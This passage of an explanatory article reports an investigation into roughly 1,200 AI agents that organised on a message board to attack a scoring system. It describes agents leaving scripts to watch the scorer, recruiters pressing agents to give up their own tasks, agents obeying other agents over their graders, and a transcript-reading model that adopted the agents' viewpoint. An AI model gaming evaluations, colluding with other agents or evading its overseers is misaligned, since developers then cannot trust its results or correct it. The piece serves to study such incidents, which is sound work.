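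OpenAI has used team rewards before, in OpenAI Five and in hide-and-seek, so a shared reward is plausible here. However, OpenAI does not mention one in its account of the causes, and it removed some information about the research model's training from the investigators' report. Training agents to delegate work would probably not by itself teach an agent to give up its own answer, because a helper that only reports back to a main agent has no answer of its own to submit.

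Delegation could also have produced this behaviour by teaching obedience. If training rewards a helper whenever the main agent succeeds, the helper can do well by following instructions without understanding their purpose. It might later treat a message from an unknown agent as an instruction and follow it even if that lowers its own grade. This explanation also assumes that OpenAI rewarded helpers for the main agent's success. Some published training methods do this and at least one does not, and OpenAI has not said which approach it used.

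The two explanations predict different behavior. If the agents had learned to value a group reward, they should have been more willing to make a sacrifice when they expected it to help more agents, whether or not anyone asked them to. If they had learned to obey, they should have been more willing when instructed or pressured, even if the benefit was doubtful.

Wijk and colleagues report observations of both kinds. When one agent first suggested leaving scripts to watch the scorer, several others close to the end of their budgets quickly tried it, before the recruiters appeared. One agent called its script altruistic, since it would not be running to see the result. This fits a learned group reward better than it fits obedience.

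Other cases look more like obedience. One agent agreed to shut down its target, reasoning that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "We should obey collective". It then tried to postpone the test by two hours, and a recruiter pressed it to keep its promise. In its final reasoning, the agent weighed the benefit to many others against its own reduced prospects, and it appears to have gone ahead. This case can support both explanations, because the agent first cited obedience and later considered the benefit to the group.

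The agent that had proposed the scripts eventually deleted its own. It estimated that its plan could help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent. Those figures seem to refer to its own chance of passing. An agent that valued hundreds of others' passes as much as its own would probably have taken the risk, so this case counts against a strong version of the group-reward explanation. Agents also did not always obey. They ignored requests to wait, argued about assignments and sometimes refused.

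Neither explanation fits every case, and both could be partly right. Since many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, a weak tendency of either kind could have been enough to make them volunteer. The agents' written reasoning can't settle the matter, because it may not be what caused their behaviour. An experiment could test this better by giving agents tasks they have a good chance of passing, and separately varying how many others a sacrifice would help and whether another agent tells them to make it.

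### What the investigators could not see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They believe they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, which is unusually good evidence about those agents. But OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, and the investigators had no comparable set from the many thousands that had not. They can therefore describe how agents behaved after joining but cannot explain why most never joined.

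They also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it deliberately deceiving them, but they could not rule that out. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say this did not affect anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

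The incident shows that agents with separate grades can organise themselves to attack a scoring system without any human asking them to, but it can't show how often this happens. The 1,200 agents don't count as independent evidence, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and they read one another's messages. If the founder had not started the board, another agent might have, since a smaller board already existed. But the group could have adopted different goals if its first day had gone differently.

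The investigators' agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has said a fuller inquiry would need to examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.
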